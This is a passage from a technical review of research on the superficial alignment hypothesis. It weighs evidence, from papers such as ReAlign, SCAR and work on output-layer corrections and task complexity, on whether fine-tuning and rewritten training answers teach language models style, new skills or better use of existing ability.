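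| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B, 3 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 examples | Mistral-7B, 6 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Answers without their questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

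With three examples, the answers alone work almost as well as complete pairs, as one would expect if the model only has to see what an answer looks like. With six examples, complete pairs work better than answers alone, and answers that have the right style but belong to other questions do more harm than good. Perhaps the mismatched pairs taught the models to ignore the question. Even so, content clearly affected the result, so the models must have learned more than style from the examples.

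### What the output layer can learn

Zhou and Lin and their colleagues left the word "superficial" loose. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of tuning and measure it. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. Its output layer, a matrix *W*, then turns *h* into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues took a base model, froze its inner layers and trained only a correction ΔW to the output layer:

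$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained the correction to reproduce the token probabilities of the tuned version of the same model. Because the model relates the words of a text to one another in its inner layers, they reasoned that the correction could change an answer's style but not improve the model's understanding of the problem.

In safety tests, the corrected Llama 2 models stopped giving harmful or toxic responses, as the fully tuned models had. At least in these models, a shallow change can account for a large shift in what a model says. The correction recovered on average 58% of the gain from full tuning in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness, measured as the share of answers that were both true and informative.

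| Llama 2 model | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base, trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base with corrected output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Fully tuned | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with a math problem. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at 68 dollars a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at 80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at 55. The base model added the three prices and answered 203. The corrected model multiplied each price by its quantity and correctly got 204, 160 and 330, but gave their sum as 894. The tuned model gave the right total, 694. For the first digit of the total, the base model's first choice was 8 and the tuned model's was 6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model must combine several earlier numbers to get the sum,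 and that changing the output layer cannot teach it to do this. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), a study of token patterns, likewise suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work implied.

The example also casts doubt on their label for what the correction did capture. They count a step-by-step structure as style, but the base model had used the wrong method, and the corrected model used the right one, with steps the base model had left out. If style is whatever can change while the claims and steps stay the same, this was a change of substance. Adjusting one layer produced this change, and such adjustments more than tripled accuracy across the GSM8K problems.

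Training on LIMA's 1,000 examples improved the 7B model's mathematics about a tenth as much as full tuning did, which weakens the claim that a small training set suffices.

### The hypothesis in bits

The output layer is only one place to look for superficial changes, and in Llama-2-7B it has about 131 million parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a model, wherever in the model the change is made.

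They define a task *T* by the inputs that may come up, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. GSM8K is such a task, with math problems as inputs and a score of 1 for a correct answer. A program *P* is any piece of code that takes an input and returns an output. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta \,\}$$

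A program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems on its own would have to contain everything needed to understand the English and work out the sums, so C(T_δ) is presumably enormous. The conditional version lets the program use the weights θ of a trained model free of charge:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small for a pretrained model. The difference is the information the model contains about the task.

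In practice, a short program is a Python script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model, which may be a prompt, a few training examples that the script uses to tune the model before answering, or a small set of weight changes. The model and standard software libraries don't count toward the length. Measuring length this way puts LIMA's argument from few examples and URIAL's argument from prompting on a single scale.

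Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress prompts and training examples, so a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is the training loss in different units, so text takes few bits when the model predicts its wording and content well.

The three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which were the script, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

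These lengths are upper limits, because no procedure can compute the true minimum and someone may yet find shorter programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also have no good way to estimate C(T_δ), so their assumption that the tasks are complex without a model is plausible but unmeasured. They set no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They see no principled way to choose one, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

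### Whether a small change must be a change of style

The formal version of the hypothesis concerns only how much information an adaptation needs, and one cannot infer from that amount whether the information is about style.

Many facts can fit in 151 kilobytes, or about 1.2 million bits. For example, a program that states the years in which bands formed would need about 20 bits to pick out one name among a million and about 7 to pick out one year among a hundred, so 1.2 million bits could hold some 45,000 such facts. A student would not learn them that efficiently, but the size alone doesn't rule out new knowledge.

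The rise in GSM8K scores is stronger evidence against the claim about format. GSM8K answers are scored on the final number, so a model that goes from under 30% to 72% is giving far more correct answers, though some of the rise may come from learning to put the number where the scoring script expects it. Chen and colleagues' donut problem shows that a shallow change can also correct the method.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Training set only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, yet accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. By the estimate above, 26 bytes can hold about seven facts about bands, so the model can hardly have learned its arithmetic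 from this training.

The experiment is limited evidence about rewritten answers for two reasons. The model had already been through instruction tuning, and it scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another group's test setup before any of this training, so part of the 15-point gain may be adjustment to the setup. Also, students learn from rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning, which did much worse than reinforcement learning in the experiment, reaching only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a student copying an answer has to store its irrelevant details along with its useful structure, because nothing in the data separates them.

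Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that all these gains come from better access to abilities the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory of their result, that the model already stores the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps toward longer answers. Lambert calls the general idea elicitation. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which a team keeps for the season while making the car much faster by other means.

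The reply is convincing about where a model's abilities come from. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to an Olmo 3 7B with random weights, and the best program they found scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) adds some evidence from inside the models. It compares seven base models with their tuned versions and finds an internal direction associated with drawing analogies in every base model. This direction already had nearly its full effect on the output in the Qwen 2.5 base models, but it had little effect in Gemma 2 before tuning.

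But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim about format. If tuning makes a stored ability usable, the student becomes more accurate, which is useful to a developer who wants correct answers. One can still call this style, as Morris and colleagues do, but then "style" includes working through a problem before answering it. Lambert accepts the intuition behind LIMA but still calls the hypothesis wrong, comparing it to the belief that post-training is "just for vibes".

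Explaining every gain as access to existing ability is also risky, because any improvement could be explained that way after the fact. One gain in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results is hard to classify. The best program they found for the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3B model, reached 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. The extra 24 points could be ability that their programs failed to bring out. They could also be new skill, since SmolLM3's developers trained it on 3.2 trillion more tokens between the two stages and included questions based on GSM8K's training set in post-training.

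Other critics point out that accuracy on many tasks keeps rising as developers add examples, well past the first thousand. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that reaching very high scores on some tasks may require a lot of information. Lambert allows that post-training can teach new skills, but finds it hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He considers it often safer to assume that the model encountered the skill in pretraining. This assumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a student model has learned something new.

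## The view that better answers also teach skills

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) addressed this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by training base models on growing numbers of examples and measuring accuracy on tests with right answers, instead of win rates. Accuracy kept rising well past the first few hundred examples.

### Accuracy as the training set grows

They used models of seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, plus some larger Llama models of up to 70 billion. Each model trained on one kind of task, with from 100 to as many as 15,000 examples. The tasks were GSM8K's math problems, programming, instructions that a script can check, and questions that take two steps to answer. One of the two-step questions asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, so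 the model first has to identify the actress, Shirley Temple.

In each case accuracy *P*, in percent, roughly followed a power law in the number of training examples *D*:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Raghavendra and colleagues fitted the constants *a* and *b* separately for each model and task. Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 10^(1/*b*). For Llama 3 8B, *b* is 7.66 in math, so accuracy grows by about 35% with each tenfold increase. In programming *b* is 23.43, and the same increase brings only about 10%. Their fitted curves imply these accuracies on GSM8K:

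| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 48% | 62% |

The formula describes only the range they tested. It gives an accuracy of zero for an untrained model and 100% for Llama 3 8B at about 280,000 examples. With so few training sizes per curve, another slowly rising function might fit about as well. But any such function contradicts the idea that a thousand examples are enough, at least for math.

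To compare general and task-specific training, Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B once on the 1,000 LIMA examples and once on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o prefers LIMA student | GPT-4o prefers task student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
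| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge preferred the student that was right a third as often as the other, and chose the more accurate student on only about three of the 1,319 problems. But it preferred the more accurate student on the two-step questions. Some of the accuracy gap on GSM8K may come from scoring, because LIMA's examples never showed the student how GSM8K answers are laid out.

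These experiments mostly add new questions along with their answers, whereas rewriting improves the answers to questions the developer already has. In a smaller comparison that is closer to rewriting, Llama 3 8B followed instructions better after training on the last turns of a set of increasingly demanding conversations than after training on the same number of first turns. The later turns have better answers but also harder instructions, and either could explain the result.

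### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

A rising score could still come from learning the expected format. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from Llama 3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. They used GPT-4o to check each answer separately for formatting errors, reasoning errors and, in math, calculation errors, so one answer could have all three.

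Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling. This is the strongest part of their case, because it shows the two kinds of error falling at different rates in the same model. A model trained on only the first 100 examples already writes answers that look like worked solutions, but many of them are wrong.

They also report that reasoning errors correlate more closely with the total number of mistakes than formatting errors do. In math, the *r*² (the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for) is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors. This adds little, because each correlation seems to rest on only four training sizes, and GPT-4o looked for reasoning errors only in answers that were already wrong. In math, its prompt stated that the answer was incorrect. Most wrong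 answers to a word problem contain some reasoning error, so the two counts would rise and fall together in any case.

Fewer reasoning errors also don't show whether a model has learned to reason better or to make better use of the ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues leave both possibilities open when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

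### Facts newer than pretraining

A cleaner test for knowledge is to use facts that the model can't have seen. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was about the artist's name, and the two-step question was about the name of the artist's father.

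They tested the base model and a version they had first tuned on older two-step questions. Then they supplied the new facts in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model got the new facts | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the events as plain text | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
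| Training on the direct questions with answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Reading the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct questions are a weak test in the third row because the models trained on those same questions. The two-step questions were new to them, and training on questions and answers raised the base model's score on these from 12% to 37%, so supervised fine-tuning can add facts that a model then uses. This rules out the strict view that tuning can never add knowledge, but a hundred news items don't refute the claim by Zhou and colleagues that *almost* all knowledge comes from pretraining.

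Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but their figures support this less well. Training on the questions and answers added 25 points to the base model's two-step score and 28 to the tuned model's, a difference too small to mean anything with 100 questions. The tuned model finished ahead mainly because it had started ahead. Putting the event in the prompt added 44 points to the tuned model's score and only 22 to the base model's. The earlier tuning therefore clearly helped the model use a fact given in the prompt, but it may not have helped the model learn new facts from training.

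In the first row, tuning on the older questions quadrupled the score on direct questions, even though the older questions contained no news from after the cutoff. Some answers must have been guessable. Cyrus released the song in question, "Flowers", in January 2023, so a model with data up to March had a fair chance of naming the artist. A base model that gives a wrong or useless reply may therefore still have relevant information that tuning can help it use.

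Refusals also limited which models Raghavendra and colleagues could test. They left out Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B because it refused questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and their attempts to train it to answer them damaged its behavior.

### Rewriting the answers and keeping the questions

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) tests rewriting directly. Its method, ReAlign, keeps the questions in an existing training set and has ChatGPT rewrite the answers to fit a written description of a good format rather than a reference answer.

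The researchers defined 46 types of task, such as writing an email, correcting code or checking a fact, and wrote a format for each by hand. They based the formats on how GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard fell short in each task and on what users preferred. The format for math has a short analysis, a numbered solution, a list of explanations, the result and a conclusion.

A classifier first assigns each question to a type, with about 78% accuracy. For five types that depend on facts, ReAlign also runs a Google search and passes up to five snippets to the rewriter. GPT-3.5 Turbo then checks whether the format suits the question and, if so, rewrites the answer. It produces two versions, and ReAlign keeps the longer one. ReAlign leaves the original answers unchanged for stories, poems and some other types.

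ReAlign uses simple filters to catch failed rewrites, keeping the old answer if the new one is less than half as long or if only one of the two contains code. For exam questions outside mathematics, the new answer must contain the correct result. Rewriting noticeably changed between 16% and 30% of answers in the three general training sets that the researchers used. For GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems, they had ChatGPT rewrite every answer.

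They then trained LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the original or the rewritten solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training set | Test | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, rewritten | Mistral, original | Mistral, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 46.77 | 56.63 | 57.62 | 62.47 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 5.02 | 5.46 | 7.68 | 9.02 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 14.48 | 25.17 | 28.35 | 38.21 |
| MATH | MATH | 6.14 | 7.14 | 13.18 | 15.30 |

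The first row is hard to reconcile with the view that rewriting only improves judges' ratings. The questions were the same, no judge was used, and LLaMA's accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points. Sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about 1.4 points per score. The gains on the harder MATH test were much smaller, at one point for LLaMA and two for Mistral.

The other results are more modest. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-3.5 as judge, rewriting raised win rates by 1.4 to 4 points. Factuality rose for all three general sets in both GPT-4's ratings and human checks, though these covered only 100 questions. GPT-4's average rating for one of the sets, Open-Platypus, rose from 5.1 to 5.5 out of ten. Both GPT-4 and human raters judged the new students' answers more readable, though the humans called more ties. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 responded to surface format, while people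 read more closely.

They also varied how much of the Alpaca set they rewrote, and found that rewriting 5% gave 67% of the full gain in general alignment, their average of several judges' scores. They take this as a sign that models need little data to learn style, in agreement with LIMA. The 5% appears to be a share of the whole Alpaca set, of which the full method rewrites 29.9%. If so, it is about a sixth of the answers the full method rewrites. The full gain was also small, from 5.17 to 5.44 on a scale of roughly ten, so two thirds of it is 0.18 points. But scores on knowledge tests kept rising as they rewrote more answers.

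### What the rewriter changed

ReAlign prompts the rewriter to change only the format and to keep the meaning and information intact. The rewriter did not always do so in the printed examples. One rewrite does change only the style, or very nearly. The question asks how many three-digit numbers below 500 repeat a digit. The original solution counts 400 numbers, subtracts the 288 without a repeated digit and gets 112. The rewritten solution has the same steps under headings and gives the result twice.

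Another question is whether a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors. The original answer is "True." The rewritten answer explains how such vacuums navigate, names a model and warns that they may not clean carpets deeply. All of this new substance comes from the search results.

When the researchers left out the search, the factuality rating for Open-Platypus was 5.3, halfway between the original and the full method. The difference between those two is small, but the result suggests that rewriting can help without new facts. The retrieved facts can't have helped much directly unless the test questions happened to ask about them.

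In math, the most obvious possible causes of the improvement are the added explanation and the rewriter's own ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo solves about 81% of GSM8K, far more than either student, so it could have passed on better methods. As a control, the researchers had the same GPT-3.5 model write step-by-step explanations of the GSM8K answers without imposing the ReAlign format. They also tried two variants of the format, one that separates the calculations from the text and one that puts special markers around equations.

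| GSM8K training answers | Average length in tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| With explanations, no set format | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| ReAlign, calculations separate | – | 55.57% | 62.09% |
| ReAlign, marked equations | – | 57.01% | 63.61% |

Slightly longer explanations from the same stronger model gave LLaMA less than two points and made Mistral worse. So neither length nor a strong rewriter is enough to produce the gain. The organization of the solution seems to matter a good deal. This result is awkward for both sides because it looks like a finding about format, yet it changes how often the student model answers correctly.

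The evidence is less clear about which feature of the format helps. *Reformatted Alignment* concludes that formats closer to human habits work better, but LLaMA did slightly better with the marked equations than without them. The Mistral figures also differ from those in the main experiment by 3.6 points for the original answers and 5.7 for the rewritten ones, although the setup appears to be the same. Differences of a few points between formats are therefore not very reliable.

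Scoring may also contribute, because the script takes the last number in a response as the answer. A model explanation in the prompt for the MATH control ends with "4 rows of 8 people", so the script would take 8 as the answer instead of 4. The rewritten solution about three-digit numbers has the same flaw, since its last number is the 500 from the question. These errors could favor either set of answers, and someone would have to read the responses to find out which.

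### Using an ability better or gaining a new one

The student may already have had the ability behind each of these gains, and experiments on small artificial tasks give this explanation some support. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" around them. An ability that seemed lost came back after a few more training steps. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, which fits with the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found.

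A common way to test the reply is to let the model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@*k*, is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Training that makes a model more reliable therefore raises its score on a single attempt but barely changes pass@256, whereas training that adds an ability should raise both.

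Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the first pattern in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. After training on 7,500 math problems, LLaMA-2-7B solved 49.5% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 97.7% in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256). The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo write up to 960,000 more problems with solutions. Training on these raised the 7B model's single-attempt accuracy to 82.6%. They tracked pass@256 in the 70B model, where it hardly changed as the training data grew.

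They attribute the gain to more reliable individual steps. If each step is right with probability *q*, a solution of *s* steps is right with probability *q*ˢ. They estimate that *q* rose from 78.9% to 94.2% between the smallest and largest of three training sets. For a five-step problem, that would raise accuracy from 31% to 74%, which can look like a new skill even though each step improved much less.

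However, the 97.7% score comes from a model that had already trained on 7,500 problems. Li and colleagues used it in place of the base model because they assumed, citing earlier work, that fine-tuning doesn't add capabilities, which is the point in dispute. Some of the 256 attempts will also reach the right number through wrong reasoning, since GSM8K checks only the final number. And a score near 100% leaves little room for an increase.

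Harder problems leave more room for improvement, and Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, used them to look for new ability. They kept only the training problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved at least once in 256 attempts, then trained it on correct solutions written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 60% to 68%. But with more attempts per problem, the original model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it. Of 18 problems that the original model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the trained model failed seven every time.

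For comparison, they tested a public model that DeepSeek made by training the same base model on 800,000 solutions from its R1 model. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition, this student model's pass@256 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model. The base model's score was no higher with 512 attempts. So training on a stronger model's answers can take a student past what its base could do, though the difference here was four problems on a 30-problem test.

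Researchers disagree about the reason. Kim and colleagues attribute it to new knowledge in the larger training set, though nobody identified any mathematics that the student had lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which found the same effect in a 7B model, attributes it to new patterns of reasoning. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the 800,000 solutions came from another teacher, covered harder problems and outnumbered the smaller set by more than 25 to one.

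A newer approach measures how much a student takes from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record the loss ℓᵢ on each training answer just before the model first trains on it. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new answers of the same kind, *L*, and add up the differences:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

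Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model already has an ability and only needs to see what is wanted. Its first four answers take 5, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and new answers then take 1 bit each. The bits above that final level sum to 5, or 1.25 per example. With four more examples at 1 bit each, the sum is still 5, so the amount per example falls to about 0.6. A model without the ability might take 5 bits for each of the first four answers and still take 5 for a new one, so the sum is zero. If the next four take 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits and new answers then take 1, the sum over all eight becomes 22, or 2.75 per example.

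A steady fall per example suggests existing ability, and an early rise suggests learning. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. *Bits That Count* adds that when a model already has the ability, a few bits from a single example can often be enough to reach much of its best performance. In one experiment, teaching a model multiplication beforehand changed a task's pattern from an early rise to a steady fall and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure distinguishes learning from existing ability.

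Applying it to rewritten answers would take some care because models learn a format quickly, which produces an early burst of learning unrelated to ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer proper, but most of the changes in a rewritten answer are outside those tokens. The original and rewritten answers would also need identical training, since the result depends on the training procedure. The published accuracies don't show whether ReAlign's ten points came from new ability or better use of existing ability, but this method could, together with pass@256 on problems that the base model never solves.

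One experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to testing rewriting with correctness held fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions to the MATH training problems, and accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. Then they trained it on correct solutions from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, and accuracy reached 74.2%. The second set of solutions was not noticeably longer, and the model that generated it had no higher pass@256 than the base model, so the solutions probably contained little that was beyond the base model's ability. Kim and colleagues could not identify what made them better to learn from.

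## The view that wording decides how well content is learned

In Kim and colleagues' last result, a student learned far more from one set of correct solutions than from another. This fits a third view of rewriting, which holds that the student learns substance from its training answers, but their style affects how much it learns. If this view is right, a developer could make the student more accurate by rewriting the answers, without adding any facts or steps.

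The three views lead to different predictions about a rewriter that changes only the wording. If tuning teaches only style, win rates should rise and accuracy should not change. If better answers teach skills, little should change, because the rewritten answers contain no new skill. If wording decides how well content is learned, accuracy should rise.

### Three versions of the same answers

In *SCAR*, Li and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave each instruction three kinds of answer. The human answers came from Stack Exchange, for programming questions, and from the LIMA set. For the "referenced" answers, they gave a chat model the instruction and the human answer, and told it to keep the answer's meaning but write as if it had no reference. For the "direct" answers, they gave the model only the instruction.

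A rewriter can change the ideas even when told not to. Li and colleagues therefore dropped every instruction for which a referenced answer was much more or much less surprising to a language model than the human answer. That left 944 of 10,000 programming questions and 407 of LIMA's 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 then rated the helpfulness and correctness of 100 answers from each set.

CodeLlama-7B was trained on the programming answers and scored by pass@1, the share of programming problems it solves in one attempt, averaged over four programming languages. Llama 3 8B was trained on the LIMA answers and scored by its length-controlled win rate against a GPT-4 model, as judged by a Llama 3 model.

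| Training answers | Correctness, code | Pass@1 | Correctness, LIMA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.56% | 4.14 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, referenced | 3.70 | 29.82% | 4.00 | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 3.45 | 31.00% | 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Llama-2-70B, referenced | 3.54 | 29.82% | 4.11 | 3.96% |
| Llama-2-70B, direct | 2.71 | 30.89% | 4.22 | 6.25% |
| Llama-2-13B, referenced | 2.68 | 26.61% | 3.89 | 3.77% |
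| Llama-2-13B, direct | 1.70 | 26.42% | 3.48 | 6.22% |

The first two rows come closest to differing only in wording. GPT-3.5's rewrites left the rated correctness of the code answers at 3.70, yet pass@1 rose by more than three points. The gain appeared in all four languages, although the test problems are largely translations of one another. This programming result is better evidence than the win rate on LIMA, which nearly doubled, because a judge may just like the new style.

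But an unchanged average doesn't prove that the content stayed the same, because GPT-3.5 could have repaired some answers and broken others. GPT-4 also read only 100 answers per set, and it didn't run the code. The helpfulness rating did rise slightly, from 3.29 to 3.44.

Llama-2-13B's direct code answers were far more uniform in style than the human answers, but their correctness was rated only 1.70, and the student trained on them did no better than with human answers. Li and colleagues conclude that consistent style can't make up for a large deficit in quality. I find it surprising that the deficit did so little harm on this small set, since the human answers were rated more than twice as correct. On the LIMA questions, the same model's answers were again the least correct, but the student trained on them still had almost the highest win rate.

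The main result looks less solid when the student is trained on all 10,000 programming questions. Li and colleagues found that it then scored 31.65% on pass@1 with human answers and 31.66% with GPT-3.5's referenced answers, so the gain disappeared. With ten attempts per problem, the referenced answers were still about two points ahead. Bad content also lowered the score more than it had with fewer questions, as training on Llama-2-13B's direct answers gave only 25.13%.

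The other figure is CodeLlama-7B's score on the Python problems before this training, which is 29.98% on a public leaderboard. The model scored 23.45% after training on the 944 human answers and 28.58% after training on the referenced ones. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the small training set. If the leaderboard's test setup is comparable, training on the human answers made the model worse, and the rewording mainly prevented damage.

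### Consistency and familiarity

Li and colleagues attribute their results to consistent style. Many different people write on Stack Exchange, and a single rewriter gives all their answers one style. As one measure of consistency, they compared the variety of function words, such as "the" and "however", in each answer. The standard deviation across answers was 24.23 for the human code answers and 8.16 for GPT-3.5's referenced ones. Presumably a student model can learn one style quickly, leaving more of its training for the content.

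The rival explanation is familiarity, meaning that a student learns best from text it already finds probable. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the training loss per token. If a student model gives every token of an answer a probability of one half, its perplexity on that answer is 2, while a probability of one tenth gives a perplexity of 10. A developer can compute it before training begins.

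The LIMA results don't show whether win rates rose because the answers were more familiar to the model or because they were more uniform. Across the seven sets of answers, win rates rise almost steadily as average perplexity falls from 4.42 to 2.06. But the spread of perplexity within each set falls in exactly the same order, so the more familiar answers were also more uniform.

The results for code seem to be better evidence for consistency. Average perplexity was almost the same for the human answers (1.85) and GPT-3.5's referenced ones (1.84), yet pass@1 rose. However, Li and colleagues had filtered out questions whose answers differed much in perplexity. They also measured perplexity with Llama 3 8B, but the model they trained was CodeLlama-7B, which may have given different values.

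They then built a ranking model, also called SCAR, to pick training examples. It learned to score direct answers above referenced ones, and referenced answers above human ones, as long as all three were good enough. StarCoder, a 15.5B coding model, scored 40.14% after training on 2,500 examples chosen this way and 37.85% after training on the full 13,000 (averaging the scores for one and ten attempts). Students trained on SCAR's choices also generally beat students trained on the answers with the lowest perplexity. This is some evidence that consistency helps, but the ranker learned to prefer answers that resemble GPT-3.5's writing, which is different from preferring answers that resemble each other.

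### When the student does the rewriting

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) argue that a model learns better from answers worded in a way that is familiar to it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat, using 1,000 examples for most tasks. Training on human solutions to GSM8K problems raised Mistral's score from 41.3% to 43.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions raised it to 59.7%. GPT-4's solutions were also more familiar to Mistral, as measured by its perplexity, which was 2.35 on them and 4.54 on the human ones.

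GPT-4 is also much better at math than Mistral, so this comparison has the same problem as Reference-Level Feedback, where the rewriter was stronger than the model being trained. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by having GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions. For each question, they put the version more familiar to Mistral in one set and the other version in a second set. Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K after training on the more familiar set and 54.7% after training on the less familiar one. On algebra problems from MATH, it scored 30.3% and 23.1%, respectively.

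The familiar set had nearly the same perplexity as GPT-4's original solutions and gave nearly the same accuracy, so it probably consisted mostly of those solutions. The other set would then be mostly paraphrases, and Ren and colleagues don't describe checking that the paraphrases kept every step.

Ren and colleagues' other test used no stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human answers itself, with two of its own correct answers as examples of its style. The researchers kept only rewrites that ended in the right answer. They also tried training Mistral on correct answers it had produced from scratch. ECQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

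| Mistral's training answers | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| Human, rewritten by Mistral | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral's own, right final answer | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |

The GSM8K result is the best evidence for the third view. The rewritten solutions drew only on the human solutions and Mistral itself, yet they raised accuracy by 7.6 points more than the human originals did, well beyond sampling error. New knowledge does not explain this well, so Mistral must have either learned more from the same solutions or lost less of its existing ability.

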